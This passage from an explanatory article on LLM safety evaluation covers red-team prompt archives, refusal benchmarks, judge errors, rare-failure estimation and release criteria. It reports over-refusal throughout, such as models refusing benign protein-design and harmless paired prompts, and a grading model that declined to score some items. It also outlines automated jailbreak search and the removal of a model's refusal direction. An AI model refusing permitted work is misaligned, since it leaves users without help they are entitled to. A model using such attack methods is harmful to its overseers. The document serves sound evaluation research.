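Under this rule, C's prompts for weaknesses 9 and 10 would stay in the archive if they had their own cells, however well A did elsewhere. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B, and about the same share succeeded against Llama 3-Instruct 8B.

Without the similarity check in step 2, the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells, which raised a measure of overlapping wording from 0.42 to 0.79. The success rate also rose, to 99%, so comparing archives by success rate alone would favor the more repetitive one.

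Developers can use such an archive for training as well as testing. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes repeated searches over 10 risks and 12 styles to collect 800 prompts for reinforcement learning. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, fine-tuned the model on 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The success rate of the test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but prompts from a new search against the fine-tuned model succeeded 39% of the time.

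Both results show a real improvement, but they come from different kinds of tests. The test archives came from the same search against the same original model as the training archives, so their prompts resembled the training prompts. The new search could adapt to what the model had learned. A developer who only reran the old prompts would conclude that the problem was almost solved. The old prompts are still worth keeping because they can show whether a later update brings back a known failure.

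An archive built against one model can also be a weak test of another. Prompts from archives built against Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded 64% of the time against Mistral 7B, but prompts from archives built against Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time against Llama. Developers may therefore learn very little about the final version of a model from an archive built against an early, poorly defended version.

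### Coverage and its limits

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* to a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. They trained several attackers, each responsible for some of the styles, and rewarded an attack only to the extent that it succeeded in the requested category and style. They mainly measured coverage, the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-Score, the sum of the elites' scores. Each elite's score is a judge's estimated probability that the response is unsafe.

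On three open models, the new method covered 96% to 98% of cells. GFlowNets, which rewards variety in wording and meaning but not in category or style, covered 74% to 80%, and Rainbow Teaming covered 40% to 66%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the QD-Score was 102.2 for the new method and 80.2 for GFlowNets. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives about 0.7 for both methods, so almost all of the improvement came from filling more cells, not from finding stronger prompts.

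**Weak or trivial elites.** Coverage counts a cell as filled even if the model refused the prompt in it. The QD-Score adds up the cells' scores, so 77 cells with a score of 1 and 154 cells with a score of 0.5 get the same total, even though the first archive contains 77 reliable failures and the second may contain none. Wang, Xue and colleagues also plot the share of prompts above each score, which shows the difference. Even a high score may reflect a trivial case, such as mildly rude slang in the hate category, and that elite keeps its cell unless the search finds a prompt that the judge scores higher.

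People choose the grid's cells, so an archive can be full and still miss weaknesses 7 and 8 if nobody created cells for them. The 154-cell grid, for example, doesn't separate languages, and it covers only single prompts, not long conversations. When Wang, Xue and colleagues had another model relabel the attack styles, their method's QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10% but stayed above those of GFlowNets. They didn't test a different set of categories or styles.

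Automatically grouping prompts by similarity, instead of using a fixed grid, doesn't guarantee variety either. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tried four combinations of similarity measure and grouping method, with ten runs of 2,000 evaluations each. The highest-scoring prompts became less varied with all four, and keeping more groups didn't reliably preserve more variety. One combination put prompts on unrelated topics into a few very large groups.

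Each cell keeps the prompt whose response the judge rates most unsafe, so a prompt can stay in the archive indefinitely because the judge mistook a safe response for a very unsafe one. Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 rounds amount to 20 new prompts per cell on average. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe responses, independently each time, a cell that received 20 prompts would have a 33% chance of having at least one falsely counted as a successful attack, even if the model never failed.

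Nguyen and colleagues show that a judge can badly distort this kind of selection. When they judged success by checking for refusal phrases, attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of eight attacks. When they used a language model that also checked whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time, the lowest rate. In a sample of 50 selected responses from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

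A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. It misses more successes on one model and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, respectively.

Using a different judge for the final score helps if the two judges make different mistakes. An archive is also small enough for people to read in full. Samvelyan and colleagues had experts check archives of 100 cybersecurity prompts. An automated judge had scored the archives as 100% successful against each of four models, but the experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%.

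## Scoring a refusal benchmark

A red-team archive contains only requests that a model should turn down, so a model that refused everything would pass it perfectly. To catch such a model, a refusal benchmark needs harmless requests too, which makes four outcomes possible:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Right refusal | Wrong answer |
| Harmless request | Wrong refusal (over-refusal) | Right answer |

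### Two kinds of error

Suppose the developer choosing between P, Q and R also considers T, a model that refuses every prompt. T responds safely to 100% of prompts in all five risky categories, so it has the best mean and the best worst-category score. The developer couldn't rule it out with a tail average or reweighting either, because it has no weak category. If the developer adds five categories of harmless requests on the same subjects, scored by the percentage the model answers, T gets 0 in each and its worst-category score falls from 100 to 0.

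*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes something close to T that appeared during the training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. One version refused all 16 harmful prompts in the test, but also 17 of the 34 harmless ones. The developers kept a version that refused 15 of the harmful prompts and 4 of the harmless ones. Testing on harmful prompts alone would have favoured the first version.

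Over-refusal can be concentrated too. On a larger test, the final model and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, each refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts, but they refused none of the same prompts. Their over-refusal rates were identical, but their users would have run into different problems.

A single refusal rate mixes the two kinds of error. If a share h of the prompts is harmful, then

refusal rate = h × (refusal rate on harmful prompts) + (1 − h) × (refusal rate on harmless prompts),

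so it can rise because the model has become safer or because it has become less useful. Overall accuracy depends on the mix as well. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, combine 61 routine biology tasks with 46 red-team tasks. On that mix, refusing everything would be right 43% of the time and answering everything 57% of the time.

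A common alternative is Youden's J, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. J is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that refuses everything, answers everything or decides by coin flip. If every harmful prompt has a harmless partner, J is also the smallest possible share of pairs in which the model responds correctly to both prompts. The share is this low when no pair contains both kinds of error. But J weights both kinds of error equally and still averages over categories.

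### The same task at three levels of risk

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) compared 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and within each set the task stays the same while the target changes. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version usually a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict US controls. Each model received every prompt five times, and a panel of judge models classified the responses.

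A separate set of 15 prompts asks for something clearly harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. The table shows refusal rates for eight of the models, with J calculated in two ways:

| Model | All 141 prompts (%) | Benign (%) | Dual-use (%) | Clearly harmful (%) | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
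| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100.0 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7 | 4.3 | 42.1 | 10.7 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones and ranked 13th by J on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J.

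A higher refusal rate can be mistaken for an improvement in safety. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the overall rate rose from 75% to 91%, but 21 of the 23 newly refused prompts were benign. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so a test made up only of those prompts would have shown no change.

J also depends heavily on which prompts count as harmful. The dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them isn't clearly right. The online leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* now calculates J from the clearly harmful prompts instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth by the original measure to third on the leaderboard, while GPT-5.4 Mini drops from fifth to 19th, though the leaderboard has also added three models since the paper. Someone who wants a model to help with research on toxins would prefer the leaderboard's measure, while someone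 who wants it to avoid the subject would prefer the original.

Over-refusal varied widely by task. Anthropic's four models refused 44% of benign prompts on average, but the rate was 10% for predicting a protein's structure, 84% for designing enzymes and 100% for making proteins more stable. The last figure comes from 60 responses to only three different prompts. Its published 95% interval is 94% to 100%, but if each prompt is counted once, the sample is three refusals out of three, and the true rate for such prompts could be as low as 37% (the one-sided 95% bound).

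Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which suggests that they were a few standard messages, perhaps from a filter around the model. The scores therefore measure the service that customers get, and the models might behave differently without any filter.

Some responses don't fit the four outcomes neatly. About 16% of responses in the test were partial answers, which left out something substantial and added caveats. Nine of the 18 frontier models gave many partial answers to dual-use prompts, and all partial answers count as answers in the strict refusal rate.

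### Adversarial prompts with harmless versions

Attackers rarely word their requests as plainly as a researcher would. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a harmless version. One adversarial prompt asks for a famous 1950 robbery retold with modern technology, including how the robbers disable the security systems. Its harmless version asks for an account of the original robbery. A model that refuses based on subject alone would wrongly refuse the harmless version too.

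For every adversarial prompt, an expert wrote four to seven yes/no questions, such as whether the response names specific ingredients for an explosive. Three judge models answered the questions, and the risk score is the average percentage that got a majority of yes votes. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless versions that the model refused. For both scores, lower is better. These are the results for five of the 26 models, which are now well out of date:

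| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both the lowest risk score and the highest over-refusal score of all the models. Many developers would probably have preferred o1, which had a somewhat higher risk score but refused only about a quarter as many harmless prompts. But the two scores don't always trade off, since Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash did relatively badly on both.

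Each type of error needs its own breakdown by category. Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same risk score in all three subject areas, between 22.3 and 23.3, but its over-refusal score was 3.0 for political violence and 6.9 for crime. Those scores represent 4 refusals out of 132 and 13 out of 188, so the difference could still be chance. Chance has a larger effect on scores in smaller categories. OpenAI's o3 had a risk score of 3.6 on illegal weapons, far below its overall 17.2, but that category has only nine prompts. One fully harmful response in place of a safe one would have raised the score to almost 15.

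### Weak categories behind a good average

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested each model with 25 adversarial prompts for each of ten policies. The models' averages ranged from 52.4% to 86.2% safe. The averages for the policies ranged much further, from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation, so choosing which categories to include can affect an overall score more than choosing a model. When every model does badly in one category, the policy may simply be strict. The impersonation policy rules out content falsely attributed to real people, which would seem to cover an obvious parody. (Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing tool.)

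*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates a conversation's subject from the way the conversation becomes risky. It has 715 single prompts and 100 conversations of four user messages each. The conversations combine ten subjects, such as school or privacy, with ten mechanisms, such as gradually revealing a bad intention or appealing to a friendship. An automated judge scored 13 open models from −2 (clearly helps with something risky) to +2 (safe and helpful).

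Across the 13 models, the median gap between a model's overall mean in conversations and its mean on its two weakest mechanisms was 0.73 points. GLM-4-32B had the best overall mean, 1.31, but averaged only 0.15 on its two weakest mechanisms. It scored below zero in 13 of 100 conversations, including six of the ten where the user builds a relationship and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy. Failures concentrated in that kind of conversation matter a lot for a chatbot that teenagers use as a companion.

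Some of the 0.73 median gap is due to chance, however. Each mechanism has only ten conversations, and the two lowest of ten noisy averages will fall below the overall mean even if a model handles every mechanism equally well. Given how much the scores varied, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.55. GLM-4-32B's gap of 1.16 is much larger than that, and the mechanisms differed significantly when Wang and colleagues compared them over all 13 models. But the median gap on its own is weak evidence of hidden weaknesses.

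The result is clearer for the single prompts. Fifteen of them involve meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person, and every model got negative scores on at least nine of those fifteen. InternLM2.5-20B had the best average on single prompts and got negative scores on only 15% of them, but it got negative scores on 12 of the 15 prompts about meeting in person. The scores may be somewhat too harsh, because the judge gave the lower score in 38 of its 40 disagreements with one human annotator.

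The benchmark has no harmless requests, but its scale would keep T from getting a perfect score. A bare refusal scores 0, so T's mean would be about 0, which is still ahead of seven of the 13 models in conversations.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, wrote a separate scoring guide for each of 3,489 harmful prompts, sorted into 34 categories. Three open models had almost the same overall rate of unsafe responses but different rates in individual categories:

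| Unsafe responses (%) | Kimi-K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.6 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 17.8 | 26.0 | 11.6 |
| Cyberattacks and malicious code | 17.9 | 16.2 | 30.2 |
| Suicide | 14.1 | 17.2 | 23.4 |
| Self-harm | 13.6 | 21.3 | 14.3 |
| Copyright | 27.8 | 37.6 | 31.9 |

The largest gap, 14.4 points, is in the radiological and nuclear category. The percentages suggest that this category has 50 prompts, so the standard error of a gap between two models is about 8 points. Li and colleagues also singled out this gap as the largest across 34 categories, so it may well be due to chance. Differences between categories within one model are more convincing. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, responded unsafely to 34.4% of prompts about the sex industry and its products but to 1.0% of those seeking sexual content about children.

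Li and colleagues also scored usefulness from 0 to 3, with a bare refusal getting 1. GPT-OSS-120B mostly scored below 1.5, so part of its low overall rate of unsafe responses (12.1%) may come from blunt refusals. Two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K3, had similar usefulness scores (2.23 and 2.31) but different unsafe rates (8.5% and 26.8%). The usefulness score is a good way to tell helpful refusals from unhelpful ones, but it doesn't measure over-refusal, because all the prompts are harmful.

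### Chance in 44 categories

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier datasets had far more prompts about subjects like fraud than about self-harm, so it uses ten prompts in each of 44 categories. A response counts as a failure if it gives substantial help with the request, even if it begins with an apology or a warning. Many developers want a model to answer requests in some categories, such as legal advice, and they can leave those categories out.

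Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 10% in every category, so it has no weak category at all. Assuming that failures are independent, its results would look like this:

| Failures in ten prompts | Chance in one category | Expected number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 15.3 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 17.0 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 2.5 |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 0.6 |

About 15 categories would have a perfect score, and two or three would have a failure rate of 30%. The chance that at least one category has four or more failures is 1 − (1 − 0.0128)⁴⁴, or 43%. A developer who looked only at the worst category would often see a failure rate of at least 40% when the true rate is 10%.

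Now suppose that one category has a true failure rate of 40% and the other 43 stay at 10%. The chance of seeing four or more failures in at least one category rises to 78%. A bad worst-category score is therefore only modest evidence that the model has a weak category. The weak category also has a 38% chance of showing three or fewer failures, so the developer may spend time on the wrong category.

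Even a perfect score on ten prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in ten prompts is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Asking each prompt several times reduces only the error that comes from variation in the model's answers to the same prompt, since repetition adds no new prompts.

### Following up a suspect category

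The simplest remedy is to write more prompts for the categories where the first results look bad. If a category has four failures in ten, the developer could write 50 new prompts and treat ten or more failures as confirmation that the category has a problem. A category with a true failure rate of 10% would reach ten failures only about 2% of the time, while one with a rate of 40% almost always would.

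The developer should leave the original ten prompts out of the new estimate. This category was chosen because the model did badly on them, so including them would bias the estimated failure rate upward. If the true rate is 10%, the 50 new prompts would produce about five failures. Adding the original ten, with their four failures, would raise the estimate to about 9/60, or 15%. The new prompts should also be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee if someone else writes them or if the first set came from an adversarial search.

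Following up only bad results misses weak categories that scored well by chance the first time. For the most serious harms, it makes sense to write many prompts from the start. Menezes and colleagues did this for their whole test, expanding it from 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts to 218 harmful and 184 harmless ones. With 15 refusals out of 16, the 95% interval for the refusal rate would run from 72% to 99%. On the larger test, the final model refused 97.2% of harmful prompts, with an interval from 94.1% to 98.7%. The six apparent failures were few enough to read, and four turned out to be refusals whose wording the scoring program didn't recognise.

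**Partial pooling** needs no new prompts. It moves each category's estimate towards the overall failure rate m, and moves it further when the category has fewer prompts:

estimate = (failures + k × m) / (prompts + k).

Here k is the weight given to the overall rate, measured in prompts. With m = 10% and k = 20, a category with four failures in ten prompts gets an estimate of 20%, and one with no failures in ten gets 6.7%. A category with 20 failures in 50 prompts has the same raw failure rate as the first, 40%, but its estimate would be 31% because it has more data of its own.

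The developer can estimate k from how much the observed failure rates differ between categories. If all 44 categories had a true rate of 10%, chance alone would give their observed rates a standard deviation of 9.5 points. An observed standard deviation of 11.3 points would mean most of the variation is chance, and k would be 20. With a standard deviation of 15 points, k would be 5, and a category with four failures in ten would have an estimated failure rate of 30%.

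Pooling results across categories usually gives more accurate estimates on average, but, like the mean, it makes a real failure concentrated in one category look smaller. It seems best to pool only categories where failures probably have similar causes. For example, a model's good record on rude language is little evidence of whether it will explain how to build a weapon. Even with appropriate pooling, an estimated failure rate of 20% in a dangerous category should lead to more testing rather than reassurance.

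### Scores that go missing

More prompts don't help if the scoring program drops some of the results. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to grade responses to a general benchmark with six safety questions. For two of the six, Claude declined to give a score, whatever the tested model had written. The API returns a refusal as a normal reply, not as an error, so the program averaged the other four. The same thing had happened in eight earlier sets of results without anyone noticing.

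Menezes and colleagues' final model averaged 9.00 out of 10 on the four scored questions, and Tucano2-qwen averaged 9.75. Each of the two missing scores could be anything from 1 to 10, so the average over all six questions could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3 for their model and from 6.8 to 9.8 for Tucano2-qwen. These ranges overlap, so the published order could be wrong. Treating the missing scores as missing at random would also be a mistake, because the questions a judge refuses to grade are likely to be among the most sensitive. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scores behind each average and count the judge's refusals.

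Something similar may have happened in the results of Li and colleagues. In the radiological and nuclear category, MiniMax-M3's rate of 26.0% fits 13 unsafe responses out of 50. But Kimi-K2.6's 17.8% fits 8 out of 45, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 11.6% fits 5 out of 43, so five of Kimi-K2.6's responses and seven of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's may have gone unscored. If all the missing responses were unsafe, the rates would be 26% for both MiniMax-M3 and Kimi-K2.6 and 24% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the largest gap among the three models would shrink from 14.4 percentage points to 2.

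Cases can also disappear before anyone tests a model. To create their hardest prompts, Li and colleagues had language models rewrite 1,811 requests but skipped 74 because those models refused or gave unusable output. The skipped requests may well have been more extreme than the rest.

Automated judges also disagree with each other. *Who Judges the Judges?* compares seven of them, and none both caught the most unsafe responses and raised the fewest false alarms. Their reliability also varied by category, so a model can look weak in a category because the judge is strict there. The benchmark labels unclear responses "disputed" rather than safe or unsafe. A developer who leaves these out of the denominator has the same problem as with a judge's refusals. They can handle it the same way, by calculating each category's failure rate twice, counting all disputed responses first as safe and then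 as unsafe.

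## Estimating rare failures and deciding on release

A refusal benchmark usually counts a prompt as passed or failed after one response. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and usable instructions on the next. Each prompt therefore has a failure probability, and one response gives very little information about it.

If a prompt has a 0.001 probability of producing a harmful response, three responses will include one about 0.3% of the time, while 10,000 responses almost always will. A developer who tests the prompt three times will nearly always record a pass, but if a million users each sent it once, about 1,000 would get harmful responses.

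### Testing the same prompt 100 times

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark with categories based on regulations and policies. With three responses per prompt at temperature 0, the least random setting, three models failed 7% to 11% of the time and the fourth failed 31.9% of the time. Broadwater judged that someone reading these results as a normal benchmark would have found all four acceptable.

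Failures were highly concentrated. When each prompt was tried three times on each model, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures. The overall failure rate was 14.4%, so the other 18.3% of pairs must have failed about 79% of the time on average. Most of the failures in this shallow test came from a few prompts that a model got wrong nearly every time.

Broadwater then collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. This exposed prompts on which a model switched between refusing and complying. For most prompts, the estimated failure probability settled down only after 20 to 50 responses. Models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in failure probability, and their ranking changed. (Some of this may come from the scoring, because the benchmark-style score gives half credit for a refusal or a partial answer.)

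Sampling only a few responses per prompt underestimates the number of prompts that can fail, but not the mean failure rate, which has the same expected value with three responses per prompt as with 100. Broadwater's conclusion that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk therefore holds only for the number of prompts that can fail. Repeats are mainly useful for identifying unreliable prompts, and three repeats can easily miss one, since a prompt with a 10% failure probability passes three times in a row 73% of the time.

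### Sampling from a less safe version

Direct sampling requires many responses when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 responses to a single prompt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how common such rare failures are. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful response:

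| Model | One response (%) | 10,000 responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

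Their method for estimating these probabilities more cheaply is importance sampling, which works as follows:

1. Record the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing.
2. Remove part of this direction while the model writes, which makes it refuse less often.
3. Sample k responses from this altered version, and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
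4. Weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one.

With p(x) as a response's probability under the original model, q(x) as its probability under the altered version, and h(x) as 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise,

estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k responses.

Suppose the altered version responds harmfully half the time, and each harmful response is 500 times as likely as under the original. About 50 of 100 responses will then be harmful, and each is weighted by 1/500. The estimate is (50 × 1/500) / 100 = 0.001, with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate.

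In practice the weights vary a lot, so the savings are smaller than in this example. If the altered version is too different from the original, a few responses with large weights dominate the estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues tune how much of the direction to remove. They also mix the altered version with the original or switch back to the original after the first few words. With 1,000 responses per request, their estimates mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

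They also report estimating probabilities of around 0.0001 with 500 samples. The evidence for these estimates is weaker, because 10,000 direct responses would contain only about one failure at that rate. Even for a probability of 0.001, 10,000 direct responses give a 95% interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no practical amount of direct sampling could confirm.

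The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, with models that don't reason before answering. It can also miss failures if the altered version rarely gives some kind of harmful response that the original sometimes gives. An estimate from a small sample will then probably be too low.

A low failure estimate for one wording of a question is weak evidence about other wordings. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Another model, Grok-3, reworded the question 25 times without trying to trick Llama, and Llama's failure probability on the worst version was 0.28.

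Failure probabilities estimated for many prompts can help predict the worst case among new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the other 70% well. But they split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request probably had rewordings in both parts. They therefore tested predictions for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting failures on new subjects.

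### Estimating rare failures through an API

Outside testers can't alter Claude or GPT in this way. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare failures using only prompts and responses. Their method, RareTrap, searches over prompts:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed random distribution and score how bad each response is.
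2. Keep the worst 10%.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts that remain, accepting a change only if the response is still at least as bad as the cutoff, until there are 1,000 again.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the responses reach the target severity.
5. Multiply 0.1 for each cut by the final share that reached the target.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens. Three cuts and a final share of 23.3% gave an estimated probability of 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 0.00023. The estimate used 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response. In four settings where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, the average of five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval.

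The method is still a proof of concept for safety testing. Eshra and colleagues measured overlong and repetitive output, not harmful content. The prompts are random strings of about 40 tokens, unlike anything most users would write, and generating them with a different model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. Measuring harm would also require a graded score, because if the first 1,000 responses all passed a pass/fail test, there would be no worst 10% to keep.

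### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), takes real, de-identified conversations with an earlier model, has the new model rewrite the next response, and measures how often the new model misbehaves. Because the prompts come in roughly the same proportions as in real use, the average estimates how often failures will happen after release.

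The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, in tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted whether an unwanted behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time. *The Core Methodology*, a summary of the research, says the predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the simulation predicts one failure in 10,000 responses, the true rate has about an even chance of being between one in 15,000 and one in 6,700.

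Severe failures may be much rarer than that. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) gives one occurrence in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the method can measure. At that rate, a behaviour would occur 5,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily messages. The old conversations also can't show how people will change their approach once the new model is out. In a post that PulseAugur republished, OpenAI called conventional tests and red-teaming essential for rare or severe risks.

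### A release procedure

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before testing, fix the categories, the severity of a failure in each one, and the grading rules. Include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.
2. Set a maximum failure rate for each severe category.
3. Test enough prompts to show that the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below the limit.
4. Reject every candidate that misses a limit, and rank the others by their mean or another summary score.
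5. Compare the results on each prompt with the previous version's results, and investigate new failures.
6. Publish the score matrix, with the number of prompts and responses behind each cell.

As with α in the tail average, choosing the limits after seeing the results would let the developer pick the winner.

If a model has no failures on n prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Getting this bound below 5% takes at least 59 prompts, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

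For P, Q and R, suppose the limit is 20% in E, the most severe category, and 25% in each of the others. With 400 prompts per category and the failure rates from the original score matrix, the results would be:

| Model | Failures in each of A to D | Upper bound | Failures in E | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.7% | 240 | 64% | Rejected for E |
| Q | 64 | 19% | 64 | 19% | Passes |
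| R | 160 | 44% | 0 | 0.7% | Rejected for A to D |

Q is the only model the developer could release. If it had failed on 16 of 100 prompts in E, its failure rate would be the same, but its upper bound would be about 23%. That is above the limit, so the developer would need to test more prompts before releasing Q.

These limits are far too loose for something like weapon instructions. If the limit in E were 5%, Q would fail too, and all three models would go back for more training. Ranking by the mean, by contrast, always selects a model to release.

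An average failure rate of 1% across 400 prompts could mean that four prompts fail every time. For the most severe categories, the developer could also set a limit on each prompt's failure rate and use importance sampling to check it.

### Comparing a model with its previous version

If a model fails on 10 of 400 prompts before an update and on a different 10 afterward, the update has fixed ten failures and introduced ten others, but comparing the failure rates would show no change.

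Some differences between versions will be due to chance. If a prompt has a 10% failure probability in both versions, testing each version once will show an apparent new failure 9% of the time. Before treating a newly failing prompt as a regression, the developer could sample 50 responses to it from each version.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that, under automated attacks, Claude Fable 5.1 was less robust overall than Fable 5 but more robust on child safety against an attack that searches through many rewordings. Franco used a different attacker model for the newer version, which may explain some of the difference. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5, Anthropic similarly reported that the model generally performed close to earlier models, with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

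### Pass conditions in ADMITBench

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, apply strict pass conditions to the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. Each proposed action must pass five checks: the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the model has understood the hazard, the action is permitted, and its predicted physical consequences are acceptable. An action that fails any check gets no overall score. If it passes them all, its score is

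0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅,

where s₁ to s₄ measure the quality of the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the action's compliance with the rules, and its physical consequences. The last term, s₅, measures its usefulness compared with other acceptable actions.

Suppose a model diagnoses a fault correctly and proposes an effective repair that it has no authority to order. If the repair scored zero for compliance and full marks for everything else, its weighted average would be 0.80, perhaps higher than that of a permitted but less useful action. ADMITBench instead excludes the unauthorised repair from the ranking. One of its test cases concerns this kind of conflict, and the right response is to refer the decision to someone with more authority.

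Leaving out failed proposals could make the average misleading too. If 40 of a model's 100 proposals failed a check, the mean score of the other 60 might still be excellent. Misra and colleagues ask evaluators to report how many proposals fail each check and which checks each proposal fails. They also recommend testing whether different weights would change the ranking.

The framework covers only two kinds of plant so far, and its developers wrote the rules for both. They list reference results for current models as future work. The checks are also limited by the quality of the rules people write for each plant.

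### Categories in two system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra two days apart in September 2026. They break down the results differently:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
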